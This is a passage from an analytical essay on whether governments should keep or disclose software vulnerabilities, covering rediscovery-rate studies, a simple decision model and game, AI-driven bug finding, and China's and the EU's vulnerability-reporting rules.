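For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-days and exploits, a kind of collection outsiders rarely see. A private group of exploit developers, whom they nicknamed BUSBY, had collected them over 14 years. About 40% of the flaws had since become public, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, but the chance of someone else finding a given flaw was only 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

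Individual flaws varied widely around that average. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter of them didn't survive 18 months, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw predicted whether its life would be short or long. These numbers also don't fit a constant yearly risk, because at 5.7% a year only about 8% of the flaws would have been lost after 18 months. The 5.7% figure evidently depends a good deal on the counting method and is less reliable than its decimal place suggests.

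In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records to measure how often more than one person reported the same flaw. Their dataset covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. In the July version, they put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year. In October they revised it to 12.7% for the whole dataset, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

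In the July version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rate with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds. They concluded that rediscovery of flaws the US government had kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. This is weak evidence about the NSA because it is an upper bound based on a guess about a secret number. Herr drew a more modest practical conclusion when he told CyberScoop that, with a rate this high, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more closely.

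The gap between 5.7% and 12.7% probably comes more from which flaws each study counted than from error in either. BUSBY's developers kept flaws that they could turn into working exploits, and they had good reason to prefer ones that others would miss. The people in Herr's data were searching popular products, often for rewards and with similar tools, so they were more likely to find the same flaws. An intelligence agency's collection is likely to be more like BUSBY's.

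Both methods also have a serious gap, because they miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, as a rival intelligence service would. Lawfare similarly argues that how often flaws become public, which the RAND study measured, "doesn't quite match" what worries critics of the government's process. It also warns that the study's dataset is small and may be unusual.

Ablon and Herr presented their work together at the Black Hat security conference that summer, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. One consideration they discussed was how densely vulnerabilities are packed into software. If a program has thousands, two searchers will seldom find the same one, and fixing one hardly hinders an attacker who has others. Searchers will often find the same ones in a program with only a few dozen, and each fix hinders attackers more. Evidence on whether searching depletes the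 supply is mixed. *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found fewer vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

### A rule for keeping or disclosing

A simple rule shows why the difference between the studies matters. It is an illustration, and no government is known to use it. Let v be what a kept flaw is worth to the state per year, r the rediscovery rate and L the loss if a rival uses the flaw first. Keeping pays while

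v > r × L

Suppose that v is 1 and L is 10, so that being attacked with the flaw once does as much harm as ten years of using it does good. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, r × L is 0.57, which is less than 1, so the state should keep the flaw secret. At 15%, the bottom of the July range, r × L is 1.5, and at the revised 12.7% it is 1.27, so in both cases the state should disclose. The break-even rate is 10%, so the decision depends on which of these credible estimates the state uses. It is just as sensitive to L, which is much harder to estimate. If L were 18, the state should disclose even at 5.7%.

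The rule leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. If theft or a leak has a 5% chance each year of exposing the flaw, the total risk at RAND's rate rises to 10.7%, and keeping the flaw secret is no longer worthwhile. The rule also leaves out the risk that a target captures the exploit when the state uses it. An agency can avoid that risk by never using the flaw, but then it gains nothing from keeping it.

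The rule also omits some reasons to keep a vulnerability secret. It treats disclosure as if it removed the danger, but publishing a flaw helps attackers target anyone who hasn't patched it. Patching costs money too. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The rule's r also counts any rediscovery, even by a student who reports the flaw and gets it fixed, in which case the state loses an intelligence source but suffers no attack.

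### When the rival faces the same choice

The rule covers one state's decision, but its rival must also decide what to do with the flaws it knows about. *Would a 'cyber warrior' protect us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models states that can either have a discovered vulnerability fixed, which protects everyone who runs the software, or stockpile it for attack and remain exposed themselves. In the model, a state's own interest can lead it to stockpile even when fixing the flaw would be better for society as a whole.

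A small version of such a game shows how that can happen. The payoffs are illustrative and not taken from the paper. Two rival states run the same software, and each has found one flaw in it. The two flaws are the same with probability r, but neither state can tell whether they are. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep its flaw secret or disclose it to the vendor. A disclosed flaw is useless to both. A kept flaw that the vendor never hears about is worth v = 1 to the state that holds it and lowers the other's payoff by L = 10.

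| What the two states do | Payoff to this state at r = 0.057 | Payoff to this state at r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 0 | 0 |
| It keeps, the rival discloses | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| It discloses, the rival keeps | −9.43 | −8.50 |
| Both keep | −9.00 | −9.00 |

At the lower rate, each state does better by keeping its flaws secret, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states keep their flaws secret and end up at −9, although each would have had 0 if both had disclosed.

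At the higher rediscovery rate, a state whose rival keeps a flaw secret does better by disclosing, because the flaw it reports may be the one the rival is holding. (The switch happens where v = r × L, as in the simple rule.) But if the rival discloses, the state still does better by keeping its own flaw secret. In the stable outcome, one state discloses and the other takes advantage of it, so a rising rediscovery rate can make disclosure worthwhile for one side without making it mutual.

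Ablon, quoted in Technology Decisions, similarly argues that disclosing a flaw the adversary doesn't know about gives the adversary the upper hand, because it can protect itself while keeping its own stock of secret flaws.

Suppose that each year there is a chance q that criminals find a flaw a state has kept secret, and that they would then do damage C to each state. A state does better to disclose the flaw, even if its rival discloses too, once q × C is greater than v, the yearly value of keeping it secret. If v is 1 and C is 10, q has to be above 10%. Mutual disclosure is then stable, and neither state has to trust the other.

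American, Chinese and Russian offices run many of the same programs, so they are exposed to the same flaws, and a vendor generally can't patch a program for one country's users alone. WannaCry, which used an American exploit and was apparently the work of North Korea, infected about a thousand computers at Russia's interior ministry and, by one Chinese security company's count, machines at nearly 30,000 institutions in China. If the United States had reported the flaw to Microsoft a few years earlier, the patch would have protected those machines too, provided someone installed it.

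A state can therefore protect a rival without speaking to it. The state reports the vulnerability to the vendor, the vendor tells everyone, and the rival doesn't need to know where the report came from. The rival's intelligence service may lose a tool it was using, which the reporting state would count as a benefit.

The overlap is only partial, though, and China has been replacing foreign software in government offices with its own. If the surname bug were in a program that only Chinese military clinics use, an American agency would protect nothing at home by reporting it, and L would be close to zero. The agency would probably keep the bug secret, despite the charter's default of disclosure. The argument from shared exposure is strongest for software that everyone depends on, such as PHP or Linux, and gets weaker as countries build separate systems.

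### What AI does to the calculation

As recently as June 2025, *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) described exploitable zero-days as difficult to find and getting harder. American agencies paid high prices for very reliable ones. If a flaw took a scarce expert months to find, someone else was unlikely to find it soon after.

By spring 2026, Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, had reported that several independent groups using AI found the same flaw while it was still under embargo. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) concluded that maintainers should therefore refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI. An AI company on the same mailing list objected that it had reported about a dozen flaws to a large project without hearing that any was a duplicate.

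The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sided with Bachmeyer. Since May 2026 they have told people in the kernel documentation to treat any bug they found with AI as public, but to withhold the code that triggers it, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The two PHP flaws that both Calif and Wiz found fit this pattern. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

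These maintainers' experiences don't establish a yearly rate. They also come from popular open-source code, where duplicate discoveries are most likely because many people are searching it with the same few models. But if duplicates regularly arrive within an embargo of weeks, r for this kind of flaw must be far higher than the 10% break-even point in the example above.

The long vulnerability lifespans in RAND's data also look out of date. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe bugs that had survived a decade or more in widely used code were several times more frequent in 2026 than before. An agency might have expected to keep such bugs secret for years. But the same review found no noticeable change yet in the time from disclosure to attack, so attackers haven't obviously gained as much from AI as bug finders have.

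A state with a better model than anyone else could still have flaws to itself for a while. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA, one of about 40 organisations with early access to Mythos, was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. However, Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached comparable autonomy in finding and confirming flaws within months. Aspen Digital mentions that a researcher has already used one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, to discover new vulnerabilities. If others can easily find a flaw after six months, the charter's yearly review comes too late.

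AI also affects v. An agency that can find a replacement in a week loses little by disclosing a flaw, so it should be less reluctant to disclose. But the rival can replace its flaws just as quickly, so disclosure does less to disarm it. These effects oppose each other, and which is larger again depends on how many flaws are left to find.

The US government has responded mainly by trying to get more flaws fixed. An executive order in June 2026 called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check them and get patches distributed. According to the law firm Steptoe, Gold Eagle's members are the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director and the heads of CISA and the NSA. The NSA's director therefore helps run Gold Eagle, and the NSA also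 runs the secretariat of the process through which the government can keep flaws secret.

That process has come under pressure to change. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive equities and wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. The abstract of her article appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the equities process. Healey and Daniel go furthest in their title, which refers to moving beyond the process. Daniel's view carries some weight because he was the White House official who publicly defended the process in 2014.

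## China's 2021 rule on reporting vulnerabilities to the state

The American and British processes deal with flaws that government agencies find or buy, while China's government also collects flaws that companies hear about. Since 1 September 2021, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (the 2021 rule) have required makers of hardware and software to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually before a fix exists. The ministry issued the rule jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among China's main cybersecurity rules.

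The rule makes it harder for another government to protect Chinese users quietly by reporting a flaw to the vendor, because a vendor that does business in China may have to tell the ministry about it. If the fix took 71 days, as PHP's did, the ministry would know about the flaw for about 69 days before users could install the fix.

### What companies and finders have to do

Suppose that the student who found the surname bug lives in Shanghai, and that the booking company sells its software in China. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out what each of them would owe. (Both are lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.)

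The company must keep a channel open for reports and store a log of them for at least six months. When it learns of the bug, it must verify it immediately, assess how much harm it could do and fix it "in a timely manner". It must also file the bug on the ministry's information-sharing platform within two days. The filing covers the flaw's technical characteristics, threat and impact, according to *China* (2024), a report by the French security firm Intrinsec. If the bug is in another supplier's component, the company must tell that supplier. It must also warn customers who need to install a patch and help them if necessary. The rule encourages but doesn't require companies to pay people who find bugs.

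A company that refuses to correct a violation of the rule, or whose violation has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000). The person in charge can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan. A large software company probably worries less about the fine than about damaging its relationship with the ministry.

The clinics have lighter duties. They count as network operators, a category that includes most companies, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*. Operators must verify and repair flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty to file anything with the ministry. A separate measure requires operators to report serious incidents, such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal data, within four hours. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity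 incident reporting framework* (2025), and covers break-ins and leaks that have already happened.

The student mostly has to follow restrictions on what she can publish and whom she can tell:

- She can't publish the flaw before the company has taken measures to fix it. If she thinks the public needs to know sooner, she and the company must assess the flaw together and report to the two ministries, which then handle publication.
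- She can't publish programs or tools made specifically for attacking systems through the flaw, and she can't exaggerate how dangerous it is.
- When she does publish, she has to include a remedy or precautions. During major national events she also needs the police ministry's approval.
- She can't give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

Much of this is ordinary CVD with penalties attached, but the rule doesn't let the finder set a deadline for the vendor. If the company hadn't acted after 90 days and the student published anyway, as under Project Zero's policy, she would break the law. Any pressure on a slow vendor has to come from the government. She also can't ask CERT/CC for help if the company ignores her, because CERT/CC is a foreign organisation and didn't make the product.

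The ban on exploit tools is harder to interpret. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take it to cover proofs of concept. Duan and Xie's wording could allow a harmless demonstration, since it refers to tools specifically for endangering cybersecurity. Given this uncertainty, a cautious researcher would probably not publish one.

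### Whether independent researchers have to report too

Many early accounts described a wider duty. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that "anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government". Paganini (2021), in *Chinese government issues new vulnerability disclosure regulations*, wrote that well-meaning hackers had to report vulnerabilities to the authorities within two days.

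The rule's wording requires vendors to report within two days and only encourages people outside the company to report. In Mok's (2021) translated summary, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the passage containing the two-day duty begins with "a network product provider". The Record's article-by-article account, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, also places the duty on vendors. HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes Article 6 as encouraging outsiders to tell the product's maker, and Duan and Xie write that filing with the ministry is also only encouraged.

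Analysts disagree about how far the duty to report extends. Stewart Scott, who led an Atlantic Council study of the rule's effects, told SC Media that the text refers to companies in some places and individuals in others, without much consistency (*Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*). Cary and Del Rosso write in their conclusion that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to report to the ministry, but they say in a footnote that researchers do seem to have that duty. Elsewhere they write that a company's duty also covers flaws in products it only uses.

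The footnote is based on a case involving Alibaba Cloud. In late 2021, the company reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. It told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, but not the ministry. According to SC Media, the government then suspended an information-sharing agreement with the company.

Alibaba found the flaw in Log4j but didn't make the software, so the rule should not have required it to report to the ministry. Officials may have read the duty more broadly than the text suggests. But Alibaba Cloud presumably also sold services that contained Log4j, in which case the flaw was in its own products and it did have to report. Or the agreement may have required more of Alibaba than the rule did. The sanction fits that explanation fairly well, since the penalties Duan and Xie list for product providers are warnings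 and fines.

For most flaws, the disagreement makes little practical difference, because the student tells the booking company and the company tells the ministry. It matters more when the maker is a foreign open-source project with no business in China, because there may be nobody with a duty to report the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese finder could report a flaw in Log4j or PHP to its maintainers without the Chinese government ever learning of it. Whatever the legal basis for punishing Alibaba Cloud, the suspension gave other Chinese companies a strong reason to tell the ministry too.

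Katie Moussouris, who had announced Microsoft's disclosure policy in 2010 and by then ran Luta Security, was worried about platforms that pay finders on vendors' behalf. She told The Record that if Western platforms had to comply to keep working with Chinese researchers, they would have to hand over reports within two days, even about non-Chinese products. That would also require a broad reading of the rule. Duan and Xie mention that platforms for collecting vulnerabilities must register with the ministry, but they list the two-day filing only under product providers.

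### Where a report goes

The booking company's report goes to a platform run by the ministry's Cybersecurity Management Bureau. Its five databases cover general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, internet-connected vehicles and mobile apps. The platform doesn't publish the vulnerabilities it receives. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can access it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, so Cary and Del Rosso had to reconstruct much of what happens inside from user instructions, procurement documents and membership lists.

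The rule requires the ministry to share the reports it receives with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, and with a notification centre at the police ministry, which also hacks targets inside China.

CNCERT/CC runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), whose purpose is to help defenders. It passes vulnerability data to a group of partner organisations that are meant to build the data into the security services they sell. Cary and Del Rosso found several partners with other interests:

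- the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on both attack and defence

A vendor's compulsory report can therefore reach an intelligence service, passing from the ministry to CNCERT/CC and then to a database partner. Cary and Del Rosso document that these organisations have access, but they don't show what the organisations receive or how soon. They write that the ministry shares a report "at some point" after receiving it, and a report that arrived after the patch would be much less useful to an attacker. They argue that organisations with offensive work to do would be negligent not to use their access, which is a reasonable guess about motive.

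CNVD's publications make the route harder to judge. From 2018 to 2020, it published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso suggest in their summary that CNVD was waiting for patches before publishing. Later they infer from the same drop that the ministry wasn't telling vendors about the flaws, because vendors that knew would have released patches and CNVD would then have published. At least one foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry's platform but hearing nothing back about those that others had found. It was also getting far fewer reports from China.

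This is consistent with a ministry that keeps the flaws it collects, or with a slow one that passes little on to anybody. Cary and Del Rosso partly allow for the second possibility by mentioning bureaucratic problems and rivalry over jurisdiction. If reports were being held up at the ministry, the intelligence office that relies on CNVD would be missing them too.

### The security ministry's own database

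The Ministry of State Security also has its own vulnerability database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD). Its name is close to CNVD's, and Intrinsec confuses the two systems when it says the compulsory two-day report goes to CNNVD. That report goes to the industry ministry.

CNNVD gets its vulnerabilities from companies that apply to be partners. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of them in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. The minimums across all tiers add up to 1,190 researchers and 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical.

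Those totals are quotas, and no outsider has counted the actual submissions. They are also unrelated to the 2021 rule. The companies agreed to supply the flaws in return for partner status, and the ministry would presumably keep receiving them if the rule were repealed. Articles about the rule sometimes treat the quotas as part of it, which makes the rule look better documented than it is.

The two systems overlap. The rule encourages outsiders to report to CNNVD as well as to the industry ministry, CNCERT/CC and the police. Of the 103 companies on membership lists for the ministry's databases, 48 also supply CNNVD. A company that sees reports through one system could pass them to the other, although the membership lists don't show whether any has.

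In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found evidence that CNNVD was withholding serious vulnerabilities from publication while Chinese hackers exploited them. This is the best precedent for suspecting the newer system of the same practice, because it involved the same intelligence service and a similar supply of reports.

Intrinsec's more recent evidence about CNNVD is weaker. The firm filled in a submission for an invented vulnerability and found that the instructions asked for the complete exploitation process and a proof of concept, with bigger rewards for fuller information. Staff would tell submitters within a day whether they had reproduced the flaw. Intrinsec treats these attempts as confirmation of a malicious purpose, but vendors and coordinators everywhere try to reproduce reported flaws. The rewards are more suggestive, since a public catalogue doesn't need working attack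 code.

Intrinsec also noticed that a critical flaw in software from the firewall maker Fortinet, announced on 9 February 2024, took more than 13 days to appear in CNNVD, and that the entry was apparently backdated. It thinks the delay was meant to give Chinese hackers time. But the flaw was already public in the American database, so the delay would mainly have kept Chinese users uninformed.

### Whether the reports feed attacks

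The most direct claim comes from Microsoft. Its *Digital Defense Report 2022* described an increase in the number of zero-days that China-based hacking groups were using, and called this a "likely" result of the 2021 rule. Microsoft sees a great many attacks, so its count deserves some weight. Its explanation deserves less. As Cary and Del Rosso point out, the rule had been in force for less than a year, which is too short to make a trend. (They rely on the increase more heavily in their own conclusion.)

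An increase would not have been surprising even without the rule, because other changes could each have given Chinese hackers more zero-days by 2022. In 2017 the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking competitions, and China started its own. The number of companies supplying CNNVD also grew tenfold in seven years.

Better evidence would be a flaw that a company filed with the industry ministry and that Chinese hackers then used before the patch came out, ideally with an exploit that resembled the filing. Neither Cary and Del Rosso nor Intrinsec describe such a case. Outsiders would find one hard to spot because the filings are secret. But a company that files regularly knows when it filed each flaw and often when attacks began, so it could check whether attacks follow filings more often than they follow reports it kept to itself. Outsiders would learn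 more from even one large vendor's figures than from a yearly count of zero-days.

The Alibaba Cloud case, which is sometimes cited here too, bears only on enforcement. It shows that the authorities wanted to hear about the Log4j flaw and were annoyed that they hadn't. A government trying to protect its own servers from one of the worst flaws in years would have reacted the same way.

It's also unclear how many companies comply. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms on the industrial-control membership list. Intrinsec guesses that the largest American technology companies fix some flaws without reporting them, or report incomplete information, but gives no evidence.

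Some compulsory reports have probably reached people who attack foreign networks, given who has access to the reports and what the security ministry did before. It is unknown how much the rule has added to what those people would have had anyway. The Record, introducing a later interview with Cary, wrote that China's state hackers receive the reports and "proceed to exploit them". That goes further than what Cary and Del Rosso had found.

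The rule could also hurt foreign defenders if Chinese researchers stopped reporting flaws to foreign vendors. Scott's team looked for this in the credits that five vendors publish with their patches. F5 and VMware credited no Chinese companies before or after the rule. Credits from Apple and Red Hat tended to rise. Microsoft's fell from 59 one month to 11 the next, around the time of the announcement, but Scott was cautious about blaming the rule because finders had probably reported those flaws one to three months earlier. *Dragon Tails*, the resulting Atlantic Council paper, concluded that such regulations can affect the supply of research, though the effect is smaller and less consistent than one might expect.

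### The case that the rule improves patching

The rule's stated aims are for product makers to fix vulnerabilities promptly, release information about them in a reasonable way and help users protect themselves. The 2019 draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), had similar aims.

These are sensible goals, especially as some researchers think many Chinese technology companies have poor security. The rule makes slow vendors answerable to a regulator that knows about the flaw and can fine them. The ministry's mobile-app database also has a team that helps companies that take too long to make repairs.

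CNCERT/CC, which may supply vulnerability information to an intelligence service, also does much routine defensive work, such as getting schools and local offices to fix their systems. In one week of January 2025, it arranged for its branches to verify and deal with 557 cases involving important local organisations, and for universities to handle another 27, according to CNVD's weekly bulletin, *信息安全漏洞周报* (2025). In one week of January 2022, the figures were 1,218 and 115 (*信息安全漏洞周报*, 2022). Single weeks vary too much to show a trend, and many of these cases probably didn't come from compulsory reports.

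Cary and Del Rosso also write that if Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can write rules that detect attacks on a flaw before its patch exists. American security companies usually learn of a flaw when somebody publishes it or when an attack hits one of their own customers, so China's arrangement could give its defenders a real advantage. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access.

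They are more sceptical about the government's need for reports within two days. According to the security company Mandiant, vendors took an average of nine days to patch a reported vulnerability in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time to use the information. But some patches take longer, and in cases like PHP's, early warning could have protected many servers. The information is also most useful to an attacker when the wait for a patch is long, so the length of the wait can't show what the reports are for.

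The draft gave vendors five days to tell the ministry about a vulnerability, 90 days to release a patch or precaution for a product, and 10 days to do so for an online service. The final rule cut the time for telling the ministry to two days and added a ban on telling foreigners. In Duan and Xie's summary, it sets no fixed deadline for patches and requires only that they be timely. Dropping the deadline suggests that patching was not the drafters' main concern.

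Some people in the Chinese security industry had openly argued for keeping vulnerabilities within the country. In 2017 the head of the security company Qihoo 360 called them "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". A Chinese official could still want both quick patches for Chinese hospitals and early access to flaws in everyone else's systems. One rule can serve both aims because a report doesn't have to come with any promise about how the government will use it. The US equities process at least requires agencies to debate how the government should use a vulnerability.

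### Europe's 24-hour duty

When China announced its rule, Moussouris thought the biggest problem would come if other countries copied it, because each would build up a store of unpatched flaws that its enemies could steal. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed that the system for receiving these reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was live.

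According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop the products. Independent researchers can report but don't have to.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities covered | Any in the company's products | Only those that attackers are known to be using |
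| First report | Within two days | Within 24 hours |
| Technical information | Due with the first report | General description within 72 hours, full description within 14 days after a fix is available |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | Response team in the company's home member state, and ENISA |
| Passed on to | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Response teams in other member states where the product is sold |

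If the booking company had its head office in Dublin, it would have to report the surname bug only once it had reliable evidence that somebody had used it to break into a clinic without permission, not on the day the student wrote to it. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists what the company would then have to enter at each stage. The early warning needs little more than the company, the product and a title. By 72 hours, the company has to describe the general nature of the flaw and of the exploit, along with what users can do. The full description, with the flaw's severity and impact, is compulsory only in the final report, after the fix, and no stage has a field for a proof of concept.

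The Irish response team would receive the report at the same time as ENISA and would normally share it without delay with its counterparts in the countries where clinics can buy the software. It can hold the report back if sharing would create a greater security risk, under conditions set by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). In particularly exceptional cases, if the company flags this in its 72-hour report, ENISA gets only part of that report until the Irish team releases the rest.

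Researchers objected well before the duty applied. EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), an open letter from civil-society groups, and R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements* warned that dozens of government agencies would end up with a real-time database of unpatched vulnerabilities. An experts' letter, whose 56 signatories included the EFF, an American digital-rights group, and people from Google and Trend Micro, added that governments might use the reported flaws offensively.

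The staged reports address part of this objection. A thief who read only the early warnings would learn which products were under attack but little about how. The flaws are also less secret than most that vendors file in China, since at least one attacker already has them. But a zero-day known to one criminal gang may be new to everyone else, including the member states' intelligence services. ENISA's account of the safeguards covers timing and confidentiality but includes no promise that a national team will keep a report from its own country's intelligence services. And if AI agents can build exploits from public clues, as Madhavapeddy argued about open-source embargoes, they may need only a general description of the flaw and the exploit.

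The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If the software is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA may learn of the flaw. If each were 99% likely to keep the secret, as in the earlier example with vendors, the chance that all 28 kept it would be about 75%.

Some flaws may stay on file for a long time without a fix. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's duty to report flaws continues after it stops supporting a product, but its duty to fix them ends, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in an old router, the manufacturer could report it and never release a patch.

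The Commission did plan for a break-in at the platform. If the platform is compromised, the team that first received a report should stop sharing through it until it can keep information confidential again, according to the regulation's recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The intruder may already have read the information on the platform before sharing stops.

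## What stops or helps a vulnerability report crossing a border

China's vulnerability disclosure rule forbids researchers to give unpublished details of a flaw to foreigners, but it makes an exception for the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in American software can still report it to the American company, and Chinese researchers regularly do this. Reports also reach rival countries when a vendor warns foreign security companies before releasing a patch, or when one country's response team contacts another's.

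### Chinese finders and Western vendors

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) counted whom five Western vendors credited with finding flaws. Microsoft credited organisations based in China in about a quarter of 4,355 entries. The paper also reproduces figures from a platform that pays finders on vendors' behalf. In 2021, American companies paid researchers in China $4.2 million through it, a tenth of the total. Researchers in the United States and the EU each got about 15%.

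Microsoft's credits to Chinese finders fell sharply between June and July 2020, probably more because of US policy than Chinese policy. The fall came more than a year before China's 2021 rule took effect, although a draft Chinese law that included a reporting duty became public on 2 July. On 5 June, the US Commerce Department had added the security company Qihoo 360 to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations.

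Before July 2020, Qihoo's teams had earned 691 of the 1,090 credits that Microsoft gave to Chinese organisations. Afterwards they earned 11. Fear of the draft law probably doesn't explain the fall, because other Chinese companies didn't stop at about the same time. Tencent carried on for a few months, and Baidu and Alibaba had tailed off in early 2019. Microsoft's cut to some rewards that summer doesn't fit well either, because it came ten days after the fall and other companies kept reporting the type of flaw Qihoo had specialised in.

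Scott and colleagues estimated that Microsoft would otherwise have credited Chinese organisations about 27 times a month instead of 11. They call the estimate only moderately convincing because they had one comparison series and the method works best with at least five. Credits that named no country rose by a similar amount for about five months. Microsoft may have been working through Qihoo's earlier reports without naming the company, so reports may have fallen less than credits did.

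The Entity List restricts what Americans send to Qihoo, but it doesn't stop Qihoo from reporting a bug to Microsoft. Perhaps Qihoo saw no reason to keep helping, or perhaps lawyers on either side worried that Microsoft's technical replies would count as exports. The public data don't show whether either explanation is right.

According to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, between 2021 and 2023 teams from Cyber Kunlun, OPPO and Ant Group overtook Qihoo and Tencent as the top contributors to Microsoft, Android and Apple respectively. So the 2021 rule didn't stop Chinese teams from reporting vulnerabilities to Western vendors. But Lawfare's *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* describes research from ETH Zurich that found China's recent vulnerability discovery relied heavily on "a handful" of researchers. If two or three of them changed employer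 or lost interest in foreign products, Western vendors would receive noticeably fewer reports.

### What export rules allow

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. In 2013 its members added tools for breaking into computers to the control lists. Security companies protested when the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, because a researcher might have needed an export licence to explain an exploit to a foreign vendor. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new notes and definitions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The notes exempt both from the controls on technical knowledge (The Register, *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting*, 2017).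 The exemption covers telling people who are responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the fix.

American rules are now similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that a researcher can send otherwise controlled information about an exploit abroad in order to disclose a vulnerability. But an American company generally needs a licence to send a tool that generates or delivers exploits to a Chinese government body or anyone acting for it. Entity List restrictions also apply. US government agencies generally don't need a licence to export under these rules, so this part of export law wouldn't stop Washington from telling Beijing about a flaw, though secrecy law might.

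The US government even kept a channel open for sharing vulnerability information with Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company it considered a security threat, after putting it on the Entity List in 2019. At first a temporary licence allowed several kinds of dealing. In August 2020 the government let that licence lapse and made only the cybersecurity part permanent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Companies had argued that unpatched Huawei phones and network equipment would endanger American users, especially in rural areas, and the permanent permission wrote this argument from shared exposure into law. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* quotes the permission, which covers information about vulnerabilities in items that Huawei owns, possesses or controls.

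### Microsoft's early warnings

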